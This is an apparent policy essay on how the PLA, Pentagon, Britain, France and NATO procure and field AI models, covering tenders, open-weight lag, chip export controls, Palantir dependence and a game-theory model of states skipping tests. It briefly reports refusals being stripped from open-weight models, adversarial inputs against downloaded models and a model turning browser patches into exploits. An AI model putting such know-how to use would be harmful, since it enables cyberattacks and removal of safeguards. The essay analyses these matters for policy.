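*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices from the same two years to find out who supplies the PLA. Across these notices, 3,789 organisations bid for contracts and 1,560 won at least one. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The PLA published 1,249 award notices between May and December 2024, about 20 per cent more than in the same months of 2023.

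The three researchers looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that declared no state ownership.

| Supplier | Total of disclosed values | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies with no declared state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

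Companies with no declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies got most of the money. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts. Among companies with no declared state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for translating speech and one for an "auxiliary decision-support system". Chinese ownership records are often opaque, so these companies may still have close ties to the government.

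### DeepSeek in the tenders

DeepSeek's models became popular in China in 2025, and military buyers soon began naming them in tenders. That October, Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba (NDTV, *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*). In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens over six months. Reuters could not verify all the tenders the foundation had seen. Even dozens would be a very small share of the notices on a platform that publishes around 25,000 a day.

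Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau identified. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers around Huawei's chips and is allowed to bid for classified work. Contractors like this one adapt the model and supply the hardware, so the PLA does not need to buy anything from DeepSeek itself.

McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes the most detailed requests, which are for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek and for American chips to run them.

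| Date | What the PLA unit wanted | Model or chip named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core hours on a supercomputer | Nvidia V100 or A100 |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | 16 Nvidia H100s, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| July 2025 | A server for simulations | Nvidia H20 |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparison of images | DeepSeek |

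Another request was for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack", and another was for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The August 2025 request covers work similar to what American staff do with GenAI.mil and Maven. Both militaries evidently want a model that can read a lot of material and draft documents about it.

Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found similar plans in PLA patent applications, which described using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. In December 2024 a state-owned defence institute applied to patent a way of training a military model on material from spies, intercepted signals and other sources. Recorded Future judged that the PLA had very likely used foreign models too, including some from Meta and OpenAI.

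None of this shows that the systems work. A tender records what a unit wanted when it published the notice, but the unit may have received nothing, or a system that its soldiers ignore. The tenders also leave out classified purchases, which may include the most important ones. Outsiders cannot easily check how Probasco and her colleagues read the notices, because the notices have disappeared from the internet and the researchers withhold the individual references as sensitive.

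The American evidence is better in some respects. The Pentagon publishes how many people have used GenAI.mil, and there is no comparable figure for the PLA. But neither military has published good evidence that language models improve its decisions.

### What Chinese military researchers write about speed and control

Chinese doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The PLA calls its current aim "intelligentization", which means using AI and related technologies to analyse large amounts of data, decide faster and strike more precisely. It hopes to paralyse an opponent by hitting communications, sensors and command systems, so it needs to find those targets before they move or the opponent repairs them.

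Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours, which is 3,600 times longer. Reuters could not verify the claim. The system would have spent about five thousandths of a second on each scenario, too little for a large language model to reason about each in turn, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the assessment. Human planners would have had 17 seconds per scenario, but no staff plans a battle that way, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much sooner a commander could act.

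According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also wants such tools because it lacks trust in its officers' judgement and hopes that software can make up for this weakness. But an officer with poor judgement is also less likely to notice when the software gives bad advice, so the tools may help a weak staff make mistakes faster.

Chinese military researchers know that the models can fail. Cheung and Lau cite work from the PLA's artillery academy and other institutes on DeepSeek's weaknesses. Smaller models, which suit drones, reason less deeply and sometimes produce "unstable or high-risk tactical outputs", such as assigning targets too aggressively. Response times fluctuate, results are hard to reproduce when the network is under stress, and the test samples are too small to inspire confidence. American testers face much the same problems.

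One part of the concern about control is foreign influence. Supporters of DeepSeek praise its "algorithmic sovereignty", by which they mean that China depends less on Western technology. A PLA headquarters with its own copy of a Chinese model does not have to fear that an American company will withdraw it. The Pentagon wanted similar independence from Anthropic but tried to get it through a contract.

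The other part is control over the decision itself. Some Chinese analysts fear that a model whose reasoning nobody can follow will weaken human oversight and make it hard to hold anyone responsible for a lethal mistake. Even institutions that favour DeepSeek want safeguards that preserve human authority, and Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep people in control of weapons. The concern is probably political as well as technical, because the army answers to the Communist Party, and a commander who cannot explain a model's advice cannot show that it followed the leadership's intentions. Decisions are fastest when local officers or machines make them alone, but a leadership that distrusts its officers has good reason to limit such decisions.

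### Why open-weight models weaken exclusive supply

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish the trained parameters of their leading models. A military can copy these models to a closed network, train them further on its own documents and remove many of their refusals. The developer cannot see what the military does with its copy or switch it off. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military, but the military could use DeepSeek's models even if the company objected.

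An exclusive contract with an American developer would therefore give the Pentagon an advantage over the PLA only until another developer published an equally good model. Epoch AI has estimated how long that takes by combining the results of many tests into a single capability score and measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on that score, from January to the end of May 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated three months, but the difference is too small to show that the gap is growing. The Pentagon had told Congress that Chinese language models narrowed their gap with American ones in 2024, DefenseScoop reported.

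Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), both from November 2025. That puts it about five months behind the two American models. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so a difference of a month or two for any single model means very little.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in that area. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, they will probably stay close in coding,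 where developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. The newsletter also says that another popular index may overstate how close open models are to the frontier.

A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An intelligence agency with GLM-5.3 does not need the best American model to break into a computer that has not yet received an update.

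Using open models also creates a risk for the PLA, because American analysts can download the same models and look for inputs that mislead them. Some Chinese researchers worry about this kind of manipulation. Further training on secret data would make the PLA's versions harder to predict, though it might not remove every weakness of the originals.

### Calculating the lead

What counts in a conflict is when each side can use a model, which may be long after its release. The lead in use is therefore:

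*lead = rival's delay in getting an equal model + rival's fielding time − own fielding time*

Suppose an American developer releases a model on 1 January and the Pentagon needs eight months to bring it into routine use, so its staff start using it on 1 September. A Chinese developer publishes an equally good model on 1 May, and the PLA fields it in three months, on 1 August. The PLA starts a month before the Pentagon, even though the American model came out four months earlier. If the Pentagon had needed only one month, its staff would have started on 1 February and had a six-month lead.

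The four months are Epoch AI's average for open-weight models. The other two values are assumptions, although they have some basis. Three months is the short end of the delivery times in PLA tenders, but a unit may need much longer to make a delivered system part of its routine. Eight months is a little more than the 203 days between OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil and its arrival there. The result changes considerably with other values:

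| Case | Rival's delay | Rival's fielding time | Own fielding time | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 4 | 3 | 8 | −1 |
| Pentagon fields in one month | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| PLA needs six months | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Cyber tasks, longest estimated lag | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Rival's delay doubles | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

A lead of minus one month is practically a tie. If four months correspond to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, one month corresponds to about 2, well within the margin of error. So American developers can be four months ahead of Chinese ones while the American military has no lead.

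One month is roughly the Pentagon's 30-day target, so the calculation supports the argument for faster fielding. But it does not distinguish between a month saved on paperwork and a month saved on testing, and a military that fields a faulty model first has no real lead.

An exclusive contract changes none of the three terms if foreign developers catch up through their own research. With the starting values, an equally capable open-weight model would be available to everyone four months before the Pentagon finished fielding its exclusive one. Exclusivity would help more if Chinese developers were catching up by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have reportedly distilled American models, an accusation the Chinese government rejects. Keeping a model off the open market would make distillation harder and might lengthen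 the rival's delay.

Early access also lets an agency start work sooner. If it gets a model two months before the public release, it can finish the eight months of work six months after the release, and the lead rises from minus one month to plus one. A restricted release can therefore help a state even if competitors take no longer to catch up.

### What the calculation leaves out

Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running it requires computing power. The 16 chips in the request of May 2025 could serve a laboratory, but hundreds of thousands of staff would need whole data centres. If two militaries started using equal models on the same day, one at every headquarters and the other at three, neither would have a lead under the calculation.

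A military with better data also gets better answers from the same model. The PLA is still asking for basic records of ocean temperatures and underwater noise, which it needs to detect submarines. The American military has been connecting its sensors to Maven for years and has used the system in a war. Downloading a model does not provide such data, though secret Chinese programmes may have more of it than the tenders suggest.

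Staff need training too. Maven's American users have had time to learn where it fails, but a PLA unit that receives a system three months after signing a contract may need another year before its officers know when to distrust it. That delay would add to the real fielding time, and nobody outside the PLA can measure it.

Finally, a model can match another's average score and still lack one of its capabilities. A cyber unit may face a delay of seven months even if open models trail by only four in general. If no open model can do a particular task, the delay lasts until one can, and past averages are a poor guide to when that will be.

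The military value of a lead also depends on what the technology does and when it is used. Andrew Lohn argues in a September 2026 study, summarised in CSET's *Reports*, that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how the better technology would lead to a better outcome. Six weeks with a better tool for finding submarines during a blockade could matter far more than six months with a better summarising tool in peacetime.

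### Export controls on chips

Besides fielding its own models faster, the United States tries to delay China further, mainly by restricting exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train models. In September 2022 it banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. It later relaxed its policy, and in December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of the more recent H200. Some members of Congress want to tighten the controls again through the annual defence bill.

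McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls should slow the PLA by slowing the commercial developers that make China's best models. The PLA uses those models, and many of the developers trained them on American-designed chips. The PLA also wants the chips for itself. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Reuters counted 35 patent applications from military-linked universities that mention the A100, and 15 that mention Huawei's competing Ascend chips. Zhu Qichao, a PLA colonel who leads a research centre, told Reuters in 2024 that the restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

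Nvidia disputes that its chips matter to the PLA. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American technology, and a spokesman told Reuters that China has more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. Nvidia would profit from looser controls. The tenders show that the PLA is interested in Nvidia's chips, but not how many it obtained. Some of the chips mentioned in the patents may have reached China before the ban.

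The controls have not produced a long delay so far. More than three years after the ban, open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind. Without the controls, though, the gap might have closed completely. One reason for their limited effect is smuggling, which CSET describes as large-scale. Its researchers have studied whether regulators could verify where chips are located. Another reason is that Chinese companies are learning to manage without American chips. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, reportedly trains models on Huawei's. If the controls push more developers to do the same, they may delay Chinese developers now but have less effect later.

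Controls could also lengthen the time the PLA needs to field a model, because without enough chips it cannot run a good one at many headquarters. They cannot restrict access to models that are already public, including those that American developers publish.

With the starting values, the Pentagon gains seven months of lead by cutting its own fielding time from eight months to one. Export controls alone would have to lengthen the rival's delay from four months to eleven to achieve the same gain. A smaller increase would still be useful, and the United States can pursue both policies at once. But the Pentagon controls much of its own approval process, whereas the effect of chip controls also depends on smugglers, Chinese chipmakers and any agreements between Washington and Beijing.

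## Britain, France and NATO: buying American or at home

The United States uses export controls to keep advanced chips from China. Its European allies can usually buy American technology, but they risk losing access to it after their armed forces come to depend on it. This risk became real in 2026, when Washington broke with Anthropic in February and issued an order in June that cut foreigners off from two of the company's models.

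European defence officials have talked publicly more about Palantir and satellites than about Anthropic. In October Ukraine reported restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which made it harder to use interceptor drones. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reports that the disruption heightened European concern about relying on American technology firms. It was unclear who was responsible. According to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026), Trump said "it wasn't me", while SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the US military and ultimately the president decide any limits on Starshield. Musk later said that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, its civilian service, in Ukraine.

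### Britain's second agreement without competition

The British Ministry of Defence signed its first enterprise agreement with Palantir in 2022. The ministry's award notice, *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023), puts its value at £75 million over three years, for software at all security classifications. Empty City's *Land and Expand* (2026), a legal commentator's critical essay, points out that the ministry chose Palantir without advertising the contract. On 30 December 2025 the ministry signed a second agreement, again without competition, worth £240.6 million from April 2026 to March 2029. That is about £80 million a year, more than three times the earlier rate.

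The Ministry of Defence's *UK5* (2025), a transparency notice published 13 days before the signing, gives two legal grounds. The first is that only Palantir can license and fully support the software architecture the ministry already uses. The second is that changing supplier would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. A new supplier would have to rebuild the architecture, get it accredited again and retrain staff. The ministry expected this to disrupt operations and planning and to reduce its ability to work with NATO and allied partners.

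These costs are real, and the Pentagon would face similar ones if it replaced Maven. But most of them result from the ministry's earlier decision to build on Palantir's software, and they will be higher in 2029 if it builds more. If the ministry accepts them as sufficient reason to renew the contract every time, it will never hold a competition.

The defence minister Luke Pollard cited only the second ground in a written answer to Parliament, *Ministry of Defence* (2026), and stressed the need to keep critical capabilities running. UK Defence Journal's *MoD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* reports that he cited both grounds elsewhere. The second is easier to defend because it applies even if another company could do the work.

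The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said in *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) that Palantir is not the only company able to supply the software public bodies need to connect their data. This doesn't settle whether other companies could meet defence needs, because the committee was considering the whole public sector, and a platform for hospitals does not have to handle secret intelligence. The committee also called Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness". According to LBC's *What is Palantir and why is it controversial?* (2026), the committee said it reached this view without any concern about the quality of the products. It worried that the government could lose the ability to choose its suppliers, including for national security infrastructure.

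The committee's most specific demand was that the government use a break clause to leave Palantir's contract with the National Health Service in 2027. The government refused, but announced in November 2026 that it would let the contract end in March 2029 and start looking for a replacement in the second half of 2027. The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* reports that the government expects the health procurement to take about 18 months. The defence agreement also ends in March 2029. If a defence competition took as long, the ministry would have to open it by about September 2027, and earlier to leave time for rebuilding and accreditation.

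It is hard to tell who controls what under the defence agreement. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), the notice of the signed contract, lists quarterly checks on whether the platform is available, how fast Palantir responds to problems and whether it meets each programme's needs. The notice does not mention where the data are kept, who owns the tools that staff build on the platform, or what happens if Palantir stops serving Britain.

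The answers to these questions should be in the contract. The law required the ministry to publish it within 90 days or give a reason for withholding it, but the ministry did neither. Amin (2026), in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract*, writes that an official blamed an "admin error" and that the ministry then promised a redacted copy "imminently". The copy had not appeared by 12 November. Amin also cites the Financial Times, which found that the ministry had spent a further £186 million on Palantir over ten years that is not accounted for in its published contracts.

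While the ministry was preparing and signing the agreement, it had Palantir lead a review of how it buys software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) report in *Revealed*, using papers they obtained through freedom of information requests, that Palantir recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and more extensions of existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. A large supplier knows where the rules cause delay, and the Pentagon has made similar complaints about its own rules. But Palantir would gain directly from easier extensions, and an anti-corruption group has called for the National Audit Office to examine how the ministry handles such conflicts of interest.

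### Mistral on French computers

France has chosen a domestic supplier for its language models. According to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026), the armed forces ministry notified Mistral on 16 December 2025 of a three-year framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders. The ministry had announced a first protocol with Mistral in March 2025. It has not disclosed the sum, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*.

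Under the framework agreement, Mistral's models, software and services are available to all the French armed forces, the armed forces ministry's departments and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service (Inside Telecom, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, manages the agreement. Mistral says that the models will run on French infrastructure and that it will adapt them using the forces' own data (LeMagIT, *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*, 2026).

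Some of the work is office work, such as transcription and translation. Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026) lists uses that AMIAD's deputy technical director discussed in an interview, including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic unit. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) adds joint research on robotics and on models that run inside equipment. A slightly weaker model matters more in a robot that has to interpret what its cameras see than in contract drafting, where it matters little because a lawyer will edit the draft anyway.

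France has a second source of models. The ministry built its own platform, GenIAl, and opened it to staff in December 2024, a year before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil. LeMagIT reports that GenIAl runs open-weight models, which the ministry's engineers replace regularly, and that it passed 100,000 users at the end of 2025. The ministry has not said whether Mistral's proprietary models will be added. If Mistral raised its prices or its models fell behind, staff would still have a working system for general tasks.

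Open-weight models limit how much capability France gives up by buying at home. A ministry that uses them can stay about as close to the frontier as they are, which was recently about four months behind. However, some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, and French forces could be further behind if they used only Mistral's models for sensitive work. They would also lack the most capable American cyber models unless the developers and Washington gave them access. The actual loss also depends on how quickly each military fields its models.

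French control over these tools also has limits. The ministry says that working with Mistral guarantees sovereign control, but Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026) notes that Mistral has close ties with Nvidia. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's work on adapting to new technology, warns that Europe makes no high-performance chips and has too little cloud capacity, according to Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA*. An American export ban would make it harder to add chips to French data centres or train the next model, though the chips already there would keep working.

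### NATO's six-month purchase

NATO's technology agency, the NCIA, bought the alliance its own version of Palantir's Maven platform on 25 March 2025. The system is used by Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. The NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls the purchase one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system.

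NATO saved time by not holding a competition. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) quotes a NATO representative who said that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member states. Nine months later, the British ministry gave interoperability with NATO as one reason for staying with Palantir. National purchases thus helped to justify NATO's choice, which in turn helped to justify Britain's. Each decision was reasonable by itself, but together they leave competitors with fewer and fewer potential first customers.

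Neither NATO nor Palantir has disclosed the price of NATO's Maven contract. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), published while the allies were arguing over tariffs and Ukraine, noted that no price had been given. The Vanguard USA relays a Euronews report that Palantir won a €480 million tender. That figure may be wrong, because there was no competitive tender and someone may have confused the deal with the Pentagon's 2024 Maven contract, which had a ceiling of $480 million.

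Allied Command Operations expected to start using the Maven Smart System within 30 days of the announcement. The system reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, 454 days after the purchase, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board has also fully accredited it for the alliance's classified network. Installation, testing and approval therefore took well over a year, even though the contract was agreed very quickly.

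NATO says it tested Maven extensively, but has published few details. In 2025 officials demonstrated it at the alliance's main interoperability exercise but did not formally test it there; one of them cited technical reasons. In a 2026 exercise, the Joint Warfare Centre used it to automate the exercise script and the simulated enemy's responses. That is useful, but provides little evidence of whether Maven identifies targets correctly. Vice Admiral James Morley, whose headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was about to receive the system, told Janes (2026) in March that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

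NATO's version of Palantir's platform can run models from different companies and already supports Mistral's and Meta's. The alliance can therefore use a French model on an American platform. This would have protected it from a ban on Anthropic, but a ban on Palantir would be much more serious, because the platform holds the connections to NATO's data.

The purchase covers NATO's headquarters and does not oblige any member to use Maven in its own forces. RTVI's *НАТО внедрило систему ИИ Palantir для слежения за ВС РФ*, which relays The Times, reports that Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system while France and Germany worried about dependence. Several members are now looking for something else at home, as Reuters' *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* describes:

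- France is developing Arcadia, a platform with several suppliers. It plans to award the first contracts by the end of 2026 and have a version ready for the field by mid-2027.
- Germany wants to deploy a platform from 2027. A person familiar with the matter said that its shortlist does not include Palantir.
- The Netherlands uses some Palantir software but wants a European alternative within two years.

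NATO also buys from Europe. Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025) reports that the alliance has installed SitaWare, a command system from the Danish company Systematic, for its land forces.

### What happens if access ends

Palantir says customers need not fear losing access to its software. Louis Mosley, who leads its British and European business, told Reuters in October that "there are no kill switches" and that neither the company nor the US government could turn the software off remotely. He said customers can run it without Palantir's staff. If they want help, it comes from staff who are citizens of the customer's country and have the required clearance.

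The claim is plausible for software on a closed military network, and a buyer can partly test it by running the platform for a month without Palantir's help. But a platform also needs repairs, new connections and security updates, and the British ministry has said publicly that only Palantir has the expertise to support its system fully. Both statements can be true, because Britain could probably keep working on the day Palantir left, but the platform would then grow less reliable and easier to attack every month.

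The Anthropic case shows that a military can lose the use of an AI model even if the supplier has no kill switch. Anthropic could not shut down the models it had handed over, but the US military still had to replace them because its own government ordered it to. Washington cannot give such an order to a British or German ministry. It could, however, order Palantir to stop supplying updates and support, and threatening to do so might be enough to get what it wanted.

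| | Britain | France | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Palantir, American | Mistral, French | Palantir, American |
| Value | £240.6 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Term | April 2026 to March 2029 | Three years from December 2025 | None announced |
| Where it runs | Not given in the public notices | French infrastructure | NATO's classified network |
| Known remedy if access ends | None | None | None |
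| State in late 2026 | In force, text unpublished on 12 November | In force | Accredited, spreading to more headquarters |

None of the three has a publicly known remedy if its supplier withdraws. The unpublished terms may include one, but money would be a poor substitute for the software in a war, and contracts often excuse suppliers when a government forbids them to deliver. A more useful clause would give the buyer a permanent licence, its data in a format other software can read, and a copy of the source code that a third party would release if the supplier withdrew. The buyer would also need engineers who understand the code.

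France is in a stronger position because the models run on French infrastructure and Mistral answers to French law. If Mistral refused further service, the ministry would lose future versions but could keep using the models it already had, as long as its licence or a French court allowed this. Washington has no direct authority over the arrangement, though it could restrict the supply of chips. But France depends on one company for these models, and Mistral could fail commercially or fall behind its competitors.

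### The price of a European supplier

The case for buying at home is strongest when an ally's interests might differ from Washington's. A government that expects to act alone, or fears that the United States will use its technology as leverage, cannot rely on a system that needs American permission. Control over data is another reason to buy at home. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum of Germany said that letting industry staff into national German datasets was "out of the question", according to The Vanguard USA. His objection also covers staff of German companies, so buying from a national supplier resolves it only if the military runs the system itself.

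The main drawback of buying at home is weaker capability. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data as flexibly as Maven. Vandier also said he knew of no real competitor to Palantir, although he wants Europeans to produce one within months or years. In 2025, experts described France's earlier system, Artemis, as an alternative to Maven rather than a direct competitor (Financial Times, cited in BIN.ua's *НАТО приймає на озброєння систему штучного інтелекту Palantir*).

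The source familiar with Germany's shortlist expects that within a year the candidates will do about 80 per cent of what is needed. Whether that is good enough depends on how likely a military is to lose access to the American system. Suppose Maven would meet all of a military's needs and a European system 80 per cent. If losing access to Maven would leave the military with nothing, the European system is the better choice once the chance of losing access exceeds 20 per cent. If an unsupported copy of Maven would still meet half the needs, that chance has to exceed 40 per cent.

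Most governments would probably put the risk over a three-year contract below either figure, which favours Palantir. But the calculation gives every day equal weight. Washington is most likely to withhold help in a crisis where it disagrees with its allies, when they would need the system more than usual. The 80 per cent is also one unnamed person's forecast about software that the German army has not yet fielded.

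Duplicated spending is harder to measure. France, Germany and the Netherlands may each pay to connect similar sensors, accredit similar software and train staff, while also contributing to a NATO system that does the same work. The Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, told Reuters that Europe has a lot of knowledge of AI and decision-making but "it's very fragmented". A joint purchase would spread the cost, but it would also make each country depend on the others' suppliers and export rules.

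Separate systems can also make it harder for allies to fight together. Helsing, a German defence company, says it could supply its new Clarity software to Germany's brigade in Lithuania within months. In a war, that brigade would have to exchange data with NATO headquarters that use Maven. If the brigade found a missile launcher but its software could not send the location in a form Maven can read, somebody would have to retype it, and the launcher might have moved by then. General Christian Freuding, the head of the German army, listed interoperability among the open questions and said that "we always fight in alliances".

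Common data formats would reduce this problem without requiring everyone to buy from Palantir. ERR's *NATO tippjuht* reports that Vandier wants companies to build systems that work together, so that NATO countries can switch or rotate suppliers. In the short term, he puts control of data ahead of full technological independence, and wants Europeans to own what their systems produce and decide with whom to share it. France is trying to enforce something similar through its contracts. Its procurement agency is reviewing contract clauses to require open architectures that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

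Britain could ask for the same in its next agreement even if it stays with Palantir. It has the most bargaining power before it signs, while Palantir still wants the renewal and a competitor has time to prepare an offer. Mosley says there is still demand for Palantir's products in Europe and hopes to win over Germany. If Arcadia and the German platform work in the field in 2027, the British ministry will find it harder to argue that no other supplier can meet its needs.

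## When rivalry between states leads them to test less

European governments worry about losing access to American technology, while the American and Chinese governments worry more about each other. If a rival may put a better model into use first, a few more weeks of testing can seem too risky, and this fear drives much of the argument that delay is the greater risk. But if both rivals act on it, they can end up with untested models and no lead over each other.

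### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states receive equally good models on the same day. Without knowing the other's choice, each must decide whether to test its model fully or skip the tests and field it at once. Let *G* be the gain from fielding first and *L* the loss from fielding second. Let *D* be the expected loss from accidents that tests would prevent, which is the chance of such an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. If both states make the same choice, neither gets ahead.

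| Result for one state | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 0 | −*L* |
| It skips | *G* − *D* | −*D* |

If its rival tests, a state does better by skipping tests when the gain from being first (*G*) is greater than the harm from accidents (*D*). If its rival skips them, the state does better by also skipping when the loss from being second (*L*) is greater than *D*.

| *G* | *L* | *D* | Skipping alone | Testing alone | Both skipping | Stable outcome |
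|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | Both skip |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −2 | Both test, or both skip |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Both test |

When *G* and *L* are 4 and *D* is 2, each state does better by skipping tests, whatever its rival does. A state that skips gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival tests, and −2 instead of −4 if its rival skips. So both states skip and each loses 2, although each would have had 0 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test does not solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

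If *G* falls to 1, the payoffs might describe two states that have no plan to attack but would be in serious trouble if the other attacked with a better model. A state that expects its rival to test will also test, because 0 is better than −1. If it expects its rival to skip, it will skip too, because −2 is better than −4. Both outcomes are stable, since neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Assurance therefore matters, because a state should test only if it thinks the chance that its rival will test is above two thirds. At 60 per cent, testing brings −1.6 on average and skipping −1.4, so the state skips even though it would prefer that both tested.

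With *G* and *L* at 4 and *D* at 5, both states test even without an agreement. A state certain that its rival has skipped testing still does better to test and lose 4 than to field at once and lose 5. A model that helps run missile defences might fit this case. At the other extreme, a faulty office chatbot does so little damage that both states will skip long tests and lose almost nothing. Rivalry does the most harm between these extremes, where accidents are serious but falling behind is worse.

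States also face this choice repeatedly, because developers release new models every few months. Suppose both states test until either one skips, after which both skip for good. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that skips once gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Both will keep testing if they value each round at least half as much as the one before. But the threat works only if each state can see whether the other tested, and outsiders can hardly tell whether a military has tested a model on a closed network.

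### Harm to others and exaggerated rivals

Both states test when each bears the full loss from its own accidents. Suppose the expected loss from an accident is still 5, but the state that skipped the tests bears only 2 and its rival bears 3, perhaps because a cyber agent spreads to the rival's hospitals. A state that skips alone now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is better than the 0 it gets if both test. If both skip, each loses 2 from its own accidents and 3 from the other's. Neither will switch to testing, because it would then lose 7, with 4 from fielding second and 3 from its rival's accidents. Both states therefore end up at −5 instead of 0.

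If the other 3 falls on a neutral country, the two rivals lose 2 each and the neutral country loses 6, although it made no decision. Targeting errors resemble this case because the people who die usually live outside the state that made the mistake. Having to pay compensation or angering its allies would make that state bear some of the loss and give it more reason to test.

Overestimating the rival has a similar effect. Suppose again that *G* and *L* are 4 and *D* is 5, with each state bearing its own losses. If a state wrongly believes that it would lose 10 by being second, it will skip testing whenever it expects its rival to do so. If it also believes that it would gain 6 by being first, it will skip testing whatever it expects its rival to do. An American planner who accepted without question the Chinese researchers' claim about DeepSeek's planning speed could easily make such a mistake.

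A state that wrongly believes its rival is skipping tests may also make that belief true, because if it skips tests itself, the rival has a real reason to follow. Karl Mueller makes a related point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. A government that feared a rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces might attack first, even if the rival would have no such ability.

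### Racing to the Precipice

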